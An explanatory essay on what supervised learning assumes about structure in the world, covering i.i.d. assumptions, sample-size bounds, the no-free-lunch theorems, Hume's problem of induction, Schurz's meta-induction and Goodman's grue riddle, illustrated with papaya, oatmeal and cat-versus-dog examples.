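# What inductive learning assumes about structure in the world, and why it fails on unfamiliar inputs

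## What does a supervised learner assume about the world?

Supervised learning is a way of building a predictor from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input (a photograph, a loan application, an email) with a label ("cat", "repaid", "spam"). A learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns the inputs into the labels, and people then use the rule on unlabelled inputs. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues that this method underlies a wide range of current AI, including large language models, because the labels can often be taken from the data itself. In a text, for example, the next word is the right answer for the words before it.

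This procedure does not guarantee that the rule will keep working. That requires a real and stable relation between the inputs and whatever the labels stand for, and the algorithm must find that relation rather than another that happens to fit the same examples. In this report, the structure assumption is that both conditions hold.

### Six papayas

In the textbook chapter *A Gentle Start*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and must learn to predict which ones in the market will taste good. Here is an invented record of the first six papayas the newcomer tries, plus a seventh not yet tasted.

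| Papaya | Colour | Softness (1–10) | Stall | Tasty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange | 6 | north | yes |
| 2 | green | 2 | south | no |
| 3 | orange | 5 | north | yes |
| 4 | green | 3 | south | no |
| 5 | orange | 9 | south | no |
| 6 | orange | 7 | north | yes |
| 7 | orange | 6 | south | ? |

Colour, softness and stall make up the input, and the last column holds the label. The target concept is the category that the labels express, here tastiness. A learner chooses its rule from a hypothesis class, which might be every rule of the form "tasty if the colour is C and the softness is between A and B". A rule's training error is the share of the training rows it gets wrong. Its test error, which is the figure people care about, is the share it gets wrong on labelled rows that the learner was not given.

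Textbooks use the inductive learning hypothesis to explain why a low training error should bring a low test error. Mitchell's version, in *Machine Learning* (1997), is that any rule that fits a large enough set of training examples well will also fit the examples outside that set.

One possible rule, A, is that a papaya is tasty if it is orange and its softness is between 4 and 8. Another, B, is that a papaya is tasty if it comes from the north stall. Both get all six rows right, but for papaya 7, rule A predicts "tasty" and rule B predicts "not tasty". Many other rules also fit. Two colours, ten grades of softness and two stalls make 40 possible papayas, of which six have labels. Each of the other 34 could be tasty or not, so 2^34 rules (about 17 billion) fit the table.

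More rows would help against rule B, but not against every rival. *Inductive Inference*, a set of University of Regina course notes, gives an example in which three rows of numbers all satisfy x + y = z. A rival model memorises the value of y in each row and answers y = 1 for everything else. If it had a million rows to memorise, it would fit them all and still answer y = 1 on the next unseen row. So the inductive learning hypothesis is false if we take "any rule" literally. It needs a restriction on which rules the learner may pick or tends to pick.

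That restriction is the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. The bias may be explicit, such as a short list of permitted rules, or implicit in the algorithm, such as a tendency to settle on smooth rules. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize the point that no learner can generalize without such a bias.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

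The mathematical theory of learning also assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution, which describes roughly how often each possible pair of input and label turns up in the long run. This is called the i.i.d. assumption ("independent and identically distributed"). *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on learning theory, illustrates it with a collection of cat and dog pictures, where a few stray toads would break "identically" and repeated pictures would break "independently". The notes call the assumption reasonable because it amounts to asking for a clean and well-curated dataset.

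With this in hand one can prove something. Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, gives a short version of the argument. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of the distribution. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and it gets N independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. If the hypothesis class contains C rules, the probability that any bad one survives all N examples is at most C × (1 − ε)^N. To push this below some small number δ, it is enough to have

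N ≥ (1/ε) × ln(C/δ).

For a class of 1,000 rules, an error ceiling of 5% and a 1% chance of a misleading sample, that comes to 231 examples. For the class of all 2^40 rules about papayas it comes to 647, about sixteen times the number of possible papayas, which leaves few unseen papayas to generalise to. Restricting the learner to a small class is an inductive bias, and it makes a good fit to the examples stronger evidence that the chosen rule will work on new ones.

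The proof uses both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The examples must be independent for the N probabilities to be multiplied together, and future cases must come from the same distribution for a rule's error rate on that distribution to hold for them too. Burfoot stresses that the proof does not guarantee that the class contains a rule that fits.

The assumption that examples are independent is often doubtful even within the training data. Burfoot imagines a camera in the jungle that records for twelve hours and catches a tiger for five seconds. Those five seconds could count as one example of a tiger or as 150, one per frame, each almost identical to the last. The formula requires a value for N, the number of examples, but the theory offers no way to choose it.

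An out-of-distribution input, such as a papaya from another island, comes from a different source than the training data. The proof gives no bound on the error for such inputs.

### Four parts of the structure assumption

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, describes learning as "finding a desired dependence using a limited number of observations" in *Setting of the Learning Problem*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995). The word "desired" matters because Rule B describes a real dependence in the newcomer's table, but not the one the newcomer wants. In the preface, Vapnik asks what one must know beforehand about an unknown dependency to estimate it from data. According to Vapnik, Ronald Fisher's older statistics required knowing the whole form of the dependency except for a few numbers. The newer theory requires far less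 prior knowledge, but it still requires some.

One can sort that something into four parts. The split is this reference's own way of sorting the debate and not a standard one.

A supervised learner assumes that each input has a right label. Suppose a magazine trains a model to pick its funniest cartoon, but the readers who labelled the cartoons agreed with one another no more often than they would by chance. In that case, there may be no right label for the model to learn.

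A supervised learner assumes *learnability*, meaning that the relation between inputs and outputs is of a kind its inductive bias favours. This assumption can fail even when the relation is a fixed formula. For example, a program trained on a million passwords paired with their scrambled forms still cannot unscramble the next one.

A supervised learner assumes *identification*, which means that the data distinguish the relation to be learned from other possible relations. This assumption fails if every cat in a family album is indoors and every dog is outdoors, because the label "cat" then fits the indoor setting as well as it fits the animal.

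A supervised learner assumes *persistence*, meaning that the relation it learned between inputs and outputs still holds where people use the model. A shop's sales forecast goes wrong in the week that a rival opens across the road because the relation has changed.

Most practitioners assume that a true target exists, and usually nobody objects. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, holds that the true target does not exist in the world as an object everyone can access, and that training should therefore draw on several admittedly inaccurate targets from different contributors. That claim is stronger than most cases need. Someone can deny that there is a fact about which cartoon is funniest and still think there is a fact about whether a tumour is malignant.

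### What a good test score checks

In practice, people check a model by holding back some labelled data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split into training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Suppose the newcomer tastes and labels several thousand papayas from the two stalls, sets 1,000 of them aside at random, and finds that a rule learned from the rest gets 95% of those 1,000 right. If the draws are i.i.d., the standard error of that figure is about 0.7 percentage points, so luck is no longer a serious explanation for the rule's accuracy.

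The newcomer's test checks existence, learnability and identification only for this supply of papayas. The labels follow some pattern, which is weak evidence for existence, since a taster who marks every north-stall fruit "tasty" out of friendship for the stallholder also produces a pattern. The newcomer found the pattern, which establishes learnability. The data also ruled out the rival rules that would have done badly on those 1,000 papayas, which is a limited form of identification. But if the north stall happens to sell nearly all the good fruit that season, rule B will pass the test as easily as rule A, because the held-out papayas contain the same coincidence as the training papayas.

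The held-out test does not check persistence at all, because every held-out papaya came from the same two stalls in the same season as the training papayas. If the stallholders switch suppliers next month, rule A will keep working and rule B will fail, even though both had the same test score. Holding out more of these papayas would not have revealed the difference.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this gap in text classifiers trained on several pooled datasets. It uses the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A representative classifier scored 0.997 on test examples from the same datasets as its training examples. When the researchers kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

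The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in an article on Hardt's book, reports that accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of models replicates surprisingly well. Someone buying a model can therefore trust its ranking much more than its accuracy figure.

### Is there a distribution at all?

The theory above treats "the distribution" as a thing in the world that data come from. Vapnik (2020) uses the heading "God plays dice" for this setting in lecture slides. Several recent papers object that nobody has ever observed such a distribution.

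Raginsky and Recht (2026) argue in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. They contrast this assumption with things we can check, such as sample sizes, training settings and the difference between two error rates. They add that the phrase "out-of-distribution" relies on the same assumption, since an input can only fall outside a distribution if there was one, and that people use the phrase to explain both a model's failures and its successes. This seems right, and it is a reason to define the term by source, as above, because we can check whether a scan came from a different hospital.

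Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, go further and call the usual reasoning circular. No finite record of data implies the i.i.d. assumption, so it has to be taken as an axiom. When the learner's task is to find the true probability, that axiom presupposes the structure the learner had to establish. They conclude that a machine relying on it has computed something without learning it. This is a very demanding notion of learning, since a newcomer who picks good papayas for thirty years on an unproved assumption has, in the ordinary sense, learned to pick papayas. But the premise about finite records is correct, and it shows that the guarantee depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

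A third objection is that the distribution does not exist. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, describe a population of borrowers in which only three people share a certain very favourable profile, and two of the three default. Two thirds is a poor candidate for the "true probability" of default for that profile, because one more borrower would change it drastically and no sensible lender would want a model to reproduce it. Höltgen and Williamson propose to drop the distribution and reason about a finite population of actual cases instead. They prove that, for the great majority of ways to split a large enough population into a training set and a remainder, every rule in a suitably limited class has nearly the same error rate on both.

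The theorem needs no probability. But training data usually come from the past and the remaining cases lie in the future, so the split that matters is the split by date, and the theorem doesn't show that this split belongs to the majority. Höltgen and Williamson also borrow a formula from survey statistics for the gap between a model's error in the sample and in the population. For a sample of n from a population of N, the gap equals the correlation between error and being in the sample, times √((N − n)/n), times the standard deviation of the errors. With 10,000 cases out of a million and an error rate of 10%, a correlation of just 0.01 produces a gap of about three percentage points.

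Calling the assumption "untestable" is somewhat too strong, because statistical tests of it exist. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (2025) develops one for complex kinds of data, and related methods monitor a data stream and detect changes in its distribution soon after they occur. Evidence can therefore count against the assumption for data already collected, but it cannot confirm that the assumption will hold for future data, where the learner relies on it.

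Another reply is to make the weaker assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, using a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn all the data i.i.d. from it. The unknown distribution therefore follows from a judgement of symmetry and does not have to be assumed separately. But that judgement must cover future cases as well as past ones, and treating next year's papayas as interchangeable with this year's still assumes persistence.

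Raginsky and Recht do not claim to avoid the need for an assumption either. In their bounds, error on the new sample is at most error on the old sample plus a term for how dissimilar the two samples are. They use probability only afterwards, if at all, to describe when that term is small. In one of their central results, the term depends on the rule that would fit the old and new samples together, including their labels, and nobody can find that rule until the new labels arrive. Anyone who wants the bound before then has to assume that the term will be small.

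## Can data alone justify a prediction about an unseen case?

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption about unseen cases. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that using past data to justify such an assumption is circular. For example, if last month's papayas were a good guide to this month's, we might expect this month's to be a good guide to next month's, but that inference already assumes that past patterns will continue.

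### Hume's argument

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a short version of the argument in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). Here it is applied to papayas.

1. The newcomer has eaten many soft orange papayas, all of them tasty, and concludes that the next one will be tasty.
2. This conclusion goes beyond the record, so it needs a further premise: unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume's name for this is the uniformity of nature.
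3. Logic alone cannot establish the premise, because there is no contradiction in a world where the next soft orange papaya tastes foul.
4. Experience cannot establish it either. Experience shows only that nature has been uniform so far, and the step from there to "nature will be uniform next time" already uses the premise.
5. Nothing besides logic and experience could support such a premise.
6. So the newcomer has no good reason to believe the premise, or the prediction that depends on it.

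Many people first reply that induction has worked very well in the past. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls this reply naive, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. The same circular reasoning can also support the opposite policy. Someone who always bets against past patterns has lost nearly every bet so far, so by their own rule they should expect to start winning.

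Hume's argument, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct it, also applies to the weaker claim that a prediction is probably right, because there is no contradiction in a world where inductive predictions fail most of the time.

### Counting the rules that fit

In machine learning, the claim that logic alone cannot establish the premise takes the form of the no-free-lunch theorems, the first of which date from the 1990s. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that can be proved just by counting.

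Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and a rule assigns one label to each input. A learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A rule that fits these observations can assign any of the k labels to each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) rules fit. For any unseen input and any label, k^(n−m−1) of these rules assign that label to that input, because the remaining n − m − 1 unseen inputs can each have any label. This number is the same for every label, so the fitting rules are split evenly among the possible labels of any unseen input.

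Exactly half of the 2^34 rules that fit the newcomer's six papayas label papaya 7 as tasty. Each additional labelled papaya halves the number of fitting rules, but those that remain are still evenly split on every unlabelled papaya. When 39 of the 40 possible papayas are labelled, two rules remain, and only one of them labels the last papaya as tasty.

A natural response is that most of these rules are absurd and the learner should consider only a small, sensible class. Ebtekar and colleagues have an example that shows the difficulty. The inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide equally over the 19 possible labels for input 0. Most people would guess the rule f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But the rule

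f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

fits just as well and sends 0 to 9.

One might defend the first rule by pointing out that it belongs to a class of only 361 straight lines, and a good fit within a small class is less likely to be luck. However, the second rule also belongs to a class of 361, namely the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². This class looks like a cheat because Ebtekar and colleagues built it after seeing the data, and the usual guarantees do require the learner to fix the class in advance. But a learner could have fixed this one in advance, and it would then have had exactly the same guarantee as the straight lines. The mathematics favours small classes without favouring any particular small class. (For this reason Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise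 Nelson Goodman's later riddle about which patterns to extend, and that people are wrong to trace them to Hume.)

### Three mornings of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Three mornings have eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong predictions two learners make. Both guess T on the first morning. After that, the repeater predicts that the oatmeal will be the same as yesterday's, and the contrarian predicts the opposite.

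| History | Repeater's errors | Contrarian's errors |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each learner has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, for an average of 1/2. The same holds for all 128 possible learners, including one that ignores the data and always predicts T.

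This is because, for any learner, each of the eight patterns of hits and misses matches exactly one history. If the pattern is right, wrong, right, for example, the first bowl must be what the learner, whose first guess is known, predicted. That bowl determines the second guess, which must be wrong, so the second bowl is determined too, and the third follows in the same way. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

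### Are all learning algorithms equally good?

The best-known interpretation of these results comes from David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. A scientist could instead practise anti-cross-validation and keep the one that does worst. Both procedures turn data into a rule, so the theorem covers both. Anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on "as many" possible targets as it loses on, if each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring anti-cross-validation, but sees no formal justification for favouring cross-validation without an assumption about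 the world.

Saying "as many" counts every possible world once, which gives each world the same probability. Give each oatmeal history a probability of 1/8 and suppose that the first two bowls were tasty. The remaining histories, TTT and TTN, are equally probable, so the chance of a tasty third bowl is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand tasty bowls in a row. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, George Boole made the same observation in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. They also cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this distribution the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. All learners do equally well in such a universe because none of them can learn from the data.

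Wolpert answers that the uniform distribution is only a mathematical tool, and that the theorems don't imply that we should believe in it. He also answers that pointing out that the real world is non-uniform does not justify any particular algorithm, since the world might be non-uniform in a way that favours a rival. A learner's overall performance is the sum, over all possible targets, of its performance on each target multiplied by that target's probability, so a learner does well if it performs well on the probable targets. This seems right, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't dispute it.

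The other answer is that if people disagree about which distribution over targets is correct, one can average over all possible distributions, and again no algorithm does better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same objection applies to this average. Wolpert's own proof shows that averaging evenly over all distributions gives every target the same weight, which is the uniform distribution again. The average therefore describes the same world in which nobody can learn anything, and it gives no independent support to the claim that algorithms are equivalent.

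A weaker statement survives this criticism and needs no averaging. For any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In a theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter on some distribution, while another learner makes no errors on that distribution. So no universal learner can work from data alone, and logic cannot rule out the situations in which a given learner fails. This is enough for Hume's argument, but it gives no reason to think that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally sensible.

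### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems wrongly treat a learning algorithm as something that takes only data and returns a rule. Many standard methods also need what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model, which is the user's explicit statement of what kinds of rule to consider. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, takes a sample and a hypothesis class, and returns the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Bayesian methods take a sample and a prior, which assigns starting probabilities to the possible rules. The inductive bias comes from the model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method itself has the right bias.

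One can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives. If the data are i.i.d. and the class F contains a finite number |F| of rules, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n),

where n is now the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.06. The reverse method, which picks the rule with the most errors on the sample, comes within the same distance of the *worst* rule in the class. For Sterkenburg and Grünwald this settles the matter between them. The same reasoning favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation, relative to the list of algorithms that the user wants to compare.

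This is consistent with the original theorem, which gives the two methods the same average error of 1/2 under the uniform distribution, because under that distribution the best and worst rules in the class are both nearly useless. (The theorem counts only errors on inputs outside the sample, but the distinction rarely matters. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, it changes the expected error by at most about one in a million.) In the example with 1,000 rules, the best would have an average error no lower than about 0.44 and the worst no higher than about 0.56, so picking the best rule is only slightly better than picking the worst.

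The guarantee is that the method will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class. If the class contains only bad rules, the rule it finds will also be bad. More flexible methods have the same limitation. Structural risk minimisation uses a series of classes and balances fit against the size of the class, but *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the method's guarantees are still relative to a restrictive choice made beforehand.

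This position has support from philosophers who think Hume looked for the wrong kind of premise. Elliott Sober accuses Hume of wrongly inferring, from the fact that every induction needs some assumption, that all inductions need the same one. Every lock can have a key without one key opening them all. On this local view, the newcomer relies on a claim about how papayas ripen, and a radiologist on a claim about how tumours look on a scan. Neither needs to assume the uniformity of nature, which nobody has managed to state precisely.

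Samir Okasha adds that there may be no general rules that lead from data to beliefs. He still accepts Bayesian updating, because its result depends on one's earlier opinions as well as on the data. John Norton rejects general rules altogether. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general rules but let assumptions specific to each problem enter as an input. Their view suits machine learning better, since an algorithm is a general rule.

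But the local assumptions still need justification. The newcomer's belief about how papayas ripen came from earlier observations, but inferring it from them required another assumption, and so on. Sober acknowledges that this replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a single untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter. They think the regress soon leads beyond machine learning to the ordinary problem of induction, which the theorems make neither better nor worse. Their guarantee also assumes i.i.d. data, so it doesn't support what the previous section called persistence.

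In deep learning, the hypothesis class expresses hardly any bias, because a large neural network can represent almost any function. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to settle on particular solutions among the billions that fit the training data, and no user ever wrote that bias down. Some people describe it as a preference for simplicity and an instance of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the familiar name makes the preference look like a neutral principle of method, when it is a substantive assumption about which models are good. If so, the preference needs a defence as much as the choice of hypothesis class does.

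### Can past problems supply the first bias?

The obvious defence of using certain biases is that they have worked on thousands of earlier problems, which gives engineers good reason to use them on the next one. Human brains also come with biases that have undergone billions of years of natural selection.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument undermines this defence. Suppose, generously, that a learner faces a series of N problems and learns the complete correct rule after each one. With n inputs and k labels, each problem has k^n possible rules. The series is itself one large rule that assigns one of these k^n possibilities to each position, so the earlier theorem applies to it directly. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) continuations of the series are possible, and they split evenly among all the candidate rules for the next problem.

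For example, suppose the newcomer visits nine islands, learns everything about the papayas on each, and finds that the same rule holds on all nine. The tenth island could have any of about 1.1 trillion possible rules, and only one of them is the familiar rule.

Wolpert makes a similar point with two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Without an assumption about which universes are likely, this is no evidence that Smith's algorithms will keep winning, even if Jones's always search at random.

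In their discussion of evolution, Ebtekar and colleagues describe an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if its rule returns that same number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains all rules in equal proportion, every survivor's rule is correct on those three numbers, but if the fourth day brings a new number, only 1 in 19 survives, the rate expected by chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed on past numbers, but the survivors' rules vary as much as before on all the others. The survivors could do better only if the initial population already contained a surplus of creatures with suitable rules.

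This result deserves the same caution as Wolpert's. An even count of continuations is no reason to think the tenth island will be random, and real populations never contained all rules in equal proportion. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones, which would have given evolution a bias to start from. So the theorem allows an *explanation* of why animals and machines learn well, but rules out a *justification* based on experience alone, because past problems bear on the next one only if some assumption connects them. Ebtekar and colleagues look for that assumption in an idealised learner called Solomonoff induction, which favours patterns that short computer programs can produce.

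### Giving up reliability for optimality

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that nobody can show without circularity that induction is reliable. In *In Search for Optimal Methods*, Schurz (2023) tries to show the weaker claim that induction is optimal, meaning that no available alternative does better. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who argued that induction will succeed if any method can. Schurz improves on it by applying induction to the track records of prediction methods, which he calls meta-induction, and by using a theorem from the branch of machine learning that studies how to combine expert advice.

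Spelda and Stritecky set out the main version in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*. There are m prediction methods of any kind, possibly including astrologers. In each round, every method makes a prediction and, once the outcome is known, gets a score between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions. After n rounds, a method with total score s gets the weight e^(ηs), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)). A method that falls behind therefore loses influence quickly. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a method with 700 points has nearly 900 times the weight of one with 650.

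The theorem limits the meta-inductivist's regret, which is the gap between the average score of the best method so far and the meta-inductivist's own:

regret ≤ 1.78 × √(ln m / n).

For m = 10 methods and n = 1,000 rounds, the bound is 1.78 × √(2.303 / 1,000), or about 0.085. After 100,000 rounds it is below 0.009. The number of methods matters much less than the number of rounds. With a million methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.21. It holds for every possible sequence of events, including one an adversary picks, and needs neither the i.i.d. assumption nor the uniformity of nature. It does require that the penalty for an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Probability forecasts can meet this condition, but a method that must answer yes or no cannot average the predictions of the methods it combines.

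This theorem is consistent with the no-free-lunch results. Suppose one adviser always predicts tasty oatmeal and another never does. Averaged evenly over all histories, both advisers and the meta-inductivist score 1/2, as the no-free-lunch results require. But they differ in how far they can fall behind one another. If the oatmeal is tasty on 1,000 mornings in a row, the first adviser scores 1 and the second scores 0. In any history of 1,000 mornings, the meta-inductivist scores at most 0.047 below the better adviser. So there can be a reason to prefer one method even when the averages are equal.

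Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that this is a real advantage and classes it with other "free lunches" that come from correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that makes every overall frequency of an outcome equally likely, and says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict that prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. He seems to be right about this, since the regret bound contains no probabilities over worlds.

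Schurz applies the theorem to ordinary induction by observing that inductive methods have had the best track record so far. The theorem justifies giving weight to track records, so with this observation it justifies giving weight to induction. This avoids Hume's circle because the reason for trusting track records is a mathematical proof rather than the past success of trusting them. But the conclusion is modest, since induction, the meta-inductivist and every other method in the pool would fail if the world turned chaotic tomorrow.

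Another reply to Hume also justifies generalising without guaranteeing the next prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. The policy "say yes until a non-black raven turns up" eventually settles on an answer that is right about all the ravens ever observed, whatever the ravens are like. A sceptic who never generalises will never give the right answer if all of them are black. This is a good reason to generalise, but the next raven could still be white, and the ornithologist may never know that the current answer is final.

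### What optimality means for a deployed model

Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's argument to how people deploy models. A developer tests a model on held-out data, finds the accuracy acceptable and releases it. They compare this to a contract, which is fragile because it relies on a human induction that the conditions of use will resemble the test. Nobody can justify that induction as reliable without circularity, so they propose that the contract should promise only optimality. People would record how each available training method and model has performed, and shift their reliance towards whichever currently has the best record.

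Spelda and Stritecky see public leaderboards as a step in this direction and want more of them, since the approach weakens when organisations keep their results private. But leaderboards mostly record scores on test sets, while the relevant record is of successes and failures in actual use. They recognise that such records are often unavailable.

The method also requires the correct answer to become known after each prediction. Delays in learning it increase regret in the short run. In some applications the correct answer never becomes known, as when researchers use a model to reconstruct the image of a distant celestial object from sparse telescope data, or an ancient climate from ice cores and tree rings. They can then score the model only on local or synthetic data. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that in such cases people can claim only that the model is the best choice given what is observable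 now. They conclude the same for cases where adversaries keep changing the conditions.

Even with prompt and public records, the bound guarantees little about any one model. If the best of ten models scores 0.55, a meta-inductivist is guaranteed a score of about 0.465 after 1,000 rounds. After ten rounds, the score could be as much as 0.85 below the best model's, which is almost no guarantee. The bound holds only for someone who keeps collecting results and adjusting the weights, so it does not cover a hospital that buys one diagnostic model and runs it unchanged for five years. And because the bound concerns an average over many rounds, each with a limited penalty, it does not protect against a single mistake that is too harmful to make even once.

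## Which of the patterns that fit the data should be extended?

Suppose someone answered Hume by proving that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The newcomer still couldn't predict how the next papaya will taste, because any two papayas are alike in some ways and different in others, and the proof wouldn't show which ways matter. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this gap into a puzzle he called the new riddle of induction.

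### Green and grue

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invents a word. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, with 2030 filled in as the date, an object is *grue* if either

- someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.

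Every emerald in the record is green and was examined before 2030, so it is also grue. The claims "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well. But an emerald first dug up in 2031 is grue only if it is blue, so the two claims predict different colors for it.

If all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines before 2030 have always been blue, and no emerald changes colour. So we can't reject the hypothesis on the grounds that gemstones keep their colour.

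The riddle is harder than Hume's problem in one respect. Even if we could assume that nature is uniform, the riddle would remain, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform, with every emerald sharing a property. The riddle is also harder to dismiss than the counting arguments behind the no-free-lunch theorems. "All emeralds are grue" is a single neat regularity, whereas most of the 17 billion rules that fit the newcomer's six papayas are patternless lists of answers, which one might hope to dismiss as noise.

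Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are, although both inferences have the same grammatical form. Even if every man in the room happened to be a third son, we could not infer anything from that about the next man to walk in. Goodman calls a pattern projectible if we may reasonably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and his riddle is what makes a pattern projectible.

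### Why "grue" can't be ruled out by its definition

The obvious objection to "grue" is that the word is contrived. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists two forms of this objection, that the word refers to a time and that it had to be defined in terms of other words. Along similar lines, Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, are fit for induction.

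Goodman replies with a second invented word, *bleen*, which swaps the colours in "grue". He then imagines people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words and have to define "green" and "blue" in terms of them.

| Word | For someone who starts with green and blue | For someone who starts with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| green | basic | grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen |
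| blue | basic | bleen if examined before 2030, otherwise grue |
| grue | green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue | basic |
| bleen | blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green | basic |

A grue-speaker has to mention a date to define "green", just as we do to define "grue", so the grue-speaker can raise any objection to "green" that we base on the definition of "grue". Carnap's test therefore gives opposite results depending on which language one starts from. So does the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis, if "simpler" means shorter to state.

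### A red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the riddle a machine-learning form. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. Later the network gets a photo in which that pixel is yellow.

A cat counts as 0 and a dog as 1, and a red pixel counts as 0 and a yellow one as 1. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The rule "cat" depends only on the animal, while "cat XOR pixel colour" depends on both the animal and the pixel's colour.

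| Animal | Top-left pixel | Rule "cat" answers | Rule "cat XOR pixel colour" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (0) | red (0) | cat (0) | cat (0) |
| dog (1) | red (0) | dog (1) | dog (1) |
| cat (0) | yellow (1) | cat (0) | dog (1) |
| dog (1) | yellow (1) | dog (1) | cat (0) |

The two rules agree on the top two kinds of photo, which are the only kinds in the training data, and always disagree on the bottom two. A million more photos with red pixels would not help choose between the rules, and Aaronson and colleagues note that a neural network can represent one rule about as easily as the other.

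Nobody expects a real network to start calling cats dogs because of one pixel, but the standard theorems can't explain why it doesn't, because they cover only new photos from the same source as the training photos. One could also build a learner for which the XOR rule is simpler than "cat", and it would choose the XOR rule after training on the same photos. So even when the training data, the test data and the hypothesis class are fixed, success on the yellow-pixel photos depends on which rule the learner favours by default.

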